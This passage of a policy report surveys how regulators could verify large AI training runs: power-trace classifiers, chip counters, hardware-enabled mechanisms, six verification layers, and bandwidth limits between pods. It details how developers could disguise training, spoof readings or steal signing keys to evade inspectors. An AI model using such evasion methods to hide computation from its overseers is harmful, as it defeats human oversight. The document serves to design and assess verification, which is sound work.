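The middle row is closest to what a regulator would face, since a developer could invent a disguise that nobody had catalogued. There, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught an average of 95.2% across the 18 families designed without inside knowledge of the classifier. Including the two designed with that knowledge lowered the average to 92.2%. (Gargiulo and Kulp give this average as 98.2%, which is actually the classifier's overall accuracy.)

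A determined developer would choose the best disguise available, so the average detection rate across disguises is a poor guide to what that developer could do. The family of disguises that was hardest to detect escaped detection more than half the time. It was one of the two designed with knowledge of the classifier, so keeping the classifier secret should help. Among the other families, the lowest detection rate was 59%.

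Gargiulo and Kulp added a second test for the brief power dip when the chip updates the weights. It raised detection of their hardest disguise to at least 98%. They set its threshold so that it produced no new false alarms on their ordinary recordings, so those recordings are weak evidence of how many it would cause in a data centre.

The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% on the four models timed. At those speeds, a 90-day run would take 125 to 293 days on the same chips. The hardest disguise to detect slowed training by at least 34%. A developer with spare chips could make up the lost time, but the extra chips would appear in the provider's billing records.

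### From a few chips to a frontier cluster

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at a time, all in one machine, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one GPU. Neither study tested a frontier cluster. A run on 38,000 H100s would fill 4,750 eight-GPU machines, and its signals would include traffic between machines, which neither study measured.

Large training runs may be easier to recognise, because chips alternate more distinctly between computing and exchanging gradients when thousands of them wait for each other. There is some small-scale evidence for this. When Rahman and Tajdari disguised training spread over several GPUs, their classifier still caught at least 99.6% of it, even without examples of that disguise. However, both studies provide little evidence about inference spread over many linked servers.

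The nearest evidence comes from a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues of a whole data centre's power draw. One main job, either training or inference, accounted for 90% of the peak power, and small training jobs accounted for the rest. Their method looks for a pattern that repeats about once a second and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The method needed at least two power readings a second.

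The strongest disguise tested still left 87% of runs detectable within a day. With it, training a small model to the same standard took 93% more computation.

These figures depend on how realistic the simulation is. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but the researchers had to devise the simulated inference and haven't checked it against real data. They assumed that inference has no steady rhythm, and their method identifies training by looking for one. They acknowledge that servers dedicated to reading prompts, or working through a large batch of documents overnight, might also have a steady rhythm. If so, the real false-alarm rate could be well above 1%.

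The method also can't measure the size of a run. Kimpson and colleagues note that a data centre permitted to do small training runs would produce the same kind of rhythm. An inspector would then need other records to work out which job was responsible and how many operations it had used.

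## What could make classification fail, and what could make it more reliable?

Those other records usually belong to the owner of the chips, who may be the party under inspection. A cloud customer can't alter the provider's meters, but a company that trains models in its own data centre controls the chips, the sensors and the software that reports the readings. So does a government bound by a treaty. Rahman and Tajdari collected their own data, so their 98% accuracy may not hold if the owner falsifies the readings.

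### Trusting the readings

An inspector needs three guarantees before relying on a reading. The sensor must accurately measure the activity of every chip and link. The reading must arrive unaltered, so the sensor usually signs it with a secret key and the inspector checks the signature. And the monitoring software must be the version that the inspector approved. A chip can help ensure this by blocking unapproved firmware from starting (secure boot) and by sending a signed fingerprint of the code it is running (attestation).

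A signature shows where a reading came from, but it can't correct the reading if the sensor measured the wrong thing. It also no longer proves the source once somebody extracts the signing key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call key theft the main security problem for chips that report their own location. The same weakness would affect chips that report their own workload.

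Current monitoring software falls well short of these guarantees. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) describe their network monitor, which runs on the owner's machines, as "trivially spoofable". They want the owner to attest that the monitor covers every link between servers and that nobody has changed the figures. Their prototype monitored only the links their test jobs used.

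The counters already inside chips have a similar problem. An H100 can count its operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as the cheapest way to meter a chip and the weakest against a dishonest owner. They may be good enough for a cloud company that cooperates with its regulator.

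Stronger proposals rely on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into or attached to a chip so that an outsider can trust what it reports. In one design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a second processor sits beside the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure. This processor could count operations, compare the chip's memory with the declared job, or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. The system could destroy the chip if somebody opens the enclosure.

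Another proposal would build the meter into the chip. Thousands of small circuits would each hold an allowance of computation that falls as the chip works. Ten thousand of these circuits, with 40,000 transistors each, would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Scher and Thiergart also describe offline licensing, an idea they trace partly to a 2024 report by the think tank CNAS. A regulator would issue each chip a licence for a fixed period or amount of computation, and renew it only if the chip's records matched the owner's declarations.

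None of this is ready. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test an add-on processor in less than two years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed on-chip metering among ideas without a working prototype. It cites CNAS's estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. On that estimate, if development started at the end of 2026, the chips would be widespread between 2032 and 2034.

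The same taxonomy argues for a more modest standard of security. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals that can be broken but show when somebody has done so, and chip enclosures could work the same way.

### Where outside sensors fit

Inspectors could also attach their own sensors, as Gargiulo and Kulp did with their current probe, rather than rely on the chip's electronics. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), makes such sensors one of six layers of verification.

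| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs traces of its own activity for confidential analysis | Some technical problems are unsolved, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
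| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate total computation, and trusted computers check the declared jobs against it | Inspectors need new sensors and a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | It depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence | Other countries can't easily check it |

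Baker and colleagues think that each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully built, and that several together would compensate for each other's failures. But they expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until much more research is done. The other three layers need far less preparation.

The sensors in this scheme only have to measure roughly how much computing took place, not recognise training as in the classification experiments. Inspectors then check whether the declared jobs add up to that total. To do so, they must be able to predict how efficiently a given job can run and how much power it should draw, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem.

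An outside sensor, like a built-in one, must be guaranteed to be on the right cable, cover all the chips and send its readings safely. Its advantage is that inspectors can build it themselves and examine it on each visit.

### When training looks like inference

Even accurate readings may become harder to interpret, because developers now train models partly by running them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to a problem, which is inference. A program or another model then scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely.

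The usual rule is that generating a token takes two operations per weight and training on it takes six. If the developer trains the model on every token it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. If the developer keeps only one token in ten, generation accounts for 77%. Its share of chip time would be larger still, because the arithmetic units spend time waiting for data during generation. A classifier could then correctly label most chips as doing inference without revealing that the project as a whole was training a model.

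Scher and Thiergart rated the signals that might distinguish large AI training runs from other uses of computing power. They assumed the chips belonged to a government trying to hide a training run, so their ratings are stricter than a cloud provider would need.

- They gave number formats a low rating, because developers already train some large models with the low-precision numbers that are common in inference.
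- Chip utilisation and power draw got a medium rating. They guessed that a government could make training resemble inference by accepting a slowdown of about 20%. (The disguises in the 2026 experiments cost more.)
- Changes to the weights in memory also got a medium rating. They thought a method might take up to three years to develop, but did not know how it would work or how reliable it would be.
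- Traffic between servers got a high rating, with a warning that new training methods could make it useless.

Weight changes are the most promising of these signals for reinforcement learning, but watching them requires the unfinished hardware described above, a trusted device with access to the chip's memory.

Checking the job against the owner's description of it could also help. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector briefly read the code while the owner runs an approved job, and record the power and network readings. The inspector would then need to see the code again only if the readings change. Kimpson's test of declared work showed that this kind of comparison can succeed on one chip. But a busy data centre often changes its models and software, and each change could require another look at the code.

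Inspectors could also re-run small parts of a declared job on computers that both sides trust, as Shavit proposed. They need to check only enough to show that the remaining chip time is too little for a forbidden run. At 34% utilisation, 100,000 H100s can do about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The owner would have to account for at least 62% of the chips' capacity to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations in that period, and at least 96% to rule out one of 10²⁵.

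That second figure would be hard to reach. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations might use 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference is half the European threshold, and an inspector would have to establish that it came from repeated calculations.

### When the run that matters is small

Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between the size of a run and what the model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that OpenAI's o1, after a small amount of reasoning training, did much better than GPT-4o on difficult science and mathematics questions. Epoch AI estimates that using the same amount of computation to extend GPT-4o's original training would have made almost no difference. A provider that only adds up operations would count both kinds of training equally.

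Developers can also improve results without further training, by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a system trained with 10²⁴ operations might, with heavy inference, match one trained with 10²⁶. These figures are illustrative, but a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would fall well below both the EU's threshold and the one in the revoked American order. Ansari points out that neither threshold counts inference. Even a classifier that identified every training run correctly would miss capability gained this way.

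Ansari therefore looks at 20 ways to govern inference directly, and finds that 15 use technology that large providers already sell or use. None is adequate when the organisation running the model is a government determined to break the rules. Ansari's earlier taxonomy similarly rated workload classification ready for use with cooperative providers, but not yet against deliberate evasion. These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. For *Beyond Training*, a second person rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five, and was more cautious about the other two.

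A developer could also spread a large training run across many modest sites that each look unimportant, which is a different problem from structuring among a few cloud accounts. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that rules must be designed with such runs in mind, and recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing, forensic accounting, and limits on the memory and computing power that a cluster may have without oversight. MIRI, a research institute, is more confident. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a combination of such measures is highly unlikely to miss a secret operation. However, MIRI is defending an international agreement that it drafted, and its argument depends on governments accepting inspections at short notice.

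### Limiting the traffic between groups of chips

It may be easier to make large training runs impractical than to recognise them. To do this, the owner would divide the chips into small groups, called pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. A large model could still answer users' questions from within one pod, because only prompts and answers need to cross the slow links. Inspectors would check the network equipment and use cameras to make sure nobody added a cable, but they wouldn't need to see any code or data.

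In ordinary training across pods, each pod has its own copy of the model, works through different examples, and exchanges gradients with the others at every update. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per gradient, each pod has to send and receive 2 terabytes per update. This takes 40 seconds on a link of 400 gigabits a second, and large clusters use many such links at once to shorten this. On a link of 1 gigabit a second it takes 4.4 hours, so a 90-day run would have time for only 486 updates, where a large run normally needs many thousands.

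The limit is much weaker if pods synchronise less often. In DiLoCo, each pod makes many updates to its own copy of the model before the pods combine their results. This spreads the waiting time over all those updates.

| Speed of the link | Waiting time per update, synchronising every time | Every 100 updates | Every 500 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits a second | 40 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
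| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 2.7 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 44 hours | 8.9 hours |

With one exchange every 500 updates, the 1-gigabit link causes less delay than the 400-gigabit link does with ordinary training. It isn't clear that a trillion-weight model would learn well this way. In the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite, a model with 150 million weights did about as well with 500 updates between exchanges as with ordinary training. A model with 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse with 125 updates between exchanges, and worse still with 500.

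Scher and Thiergart tried to set a limit that would still work against such methods. They began with Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained on groups of 128 H100s. Each group needed to exchange about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. They estimated that the same group would need only 85 kilobytes a second for text inference, about 1.5 million times less.

They then assumed that a developer could exchange gradients a hundred times less often and compress them a hundredfold. Training would then need 13.1 megabytes a second, only about 150 times what inference needs. Their suggested limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second falls within this narrower gap, so it would leave a little room for inference and slow training about a hundredfold. They describe the adjustment as rough, and the compression figure comes from fine-tuning, so it may not hold for training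 a model from scratch.

A limit this tight also interferes with ordinary work. Loading Llama into a pod would take 75 days, so the owner would need a supervised way to open the link occasionally. Images and video could also exceed the limit.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether traffic between servers could distinguish training from inference, using four A100 chips in two servers. Training sent 1 to 3 gigabytes of data a second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes a second, still under their proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second. Training with DiLoCo, with one exchange per 500 updates, cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected it because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second.

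Noticing a burst doesn't prevent the run, though. Even a hard limit of 1 megabyte a second would do little to stop it, since 100 gigabytes could still be sent in about 28 hours. The models in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test were also small enough to fit on one or two chips. They estimate that a modern group of 72 chips serving a large model needs about 1.4 megabytes a second for inference, so the limit that worked in their test would be too tight for that group.

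Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a much looser limit of 1 gigabit a second for each group of 72 chips, which allows for prompts with many images. Lucid Computing sells verification products, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. To make up for the looser limit, the design keeps each pod too small to hold a much larger model during training, and a router assigns incoming requests to pods at random so that the pods can't easily pass work to each other.

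Lucid Computing estimates that this would make it at least 350 times as expensive to train a model ten times the size of today's largest, which it puts at 6 trillion weights. A run that normally takes 32,000 chips three months would occupy 720,000 chips for about four years. The company had an AI model produce the analysis behind these numbers, and nobody has yet built or attacked the system.

The estimate also applies only to models too big to fit in one pod's memory. Under Lucid Computing's lower assumption of eight bytes of memory per weight during training, the trillion-weight model in the example above would need 8 terabytes. Each pod has 13.5 terabytes of its fastest memory, so that model would fit, and the design isn't guaranteed to work for it.

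Traffic limits do little about reinforcement learning either, to the extent that it consists of inference, and they don't stop training inside a single pod. They could also obstruct legitimate work such as large scientific simulations, which often need to pass data quickly between machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test any such simulations. If inspectors exempted the chips that run them, inspectors would again have to identify what a group of well-connected chips was doing, as in Shavit's scheme.
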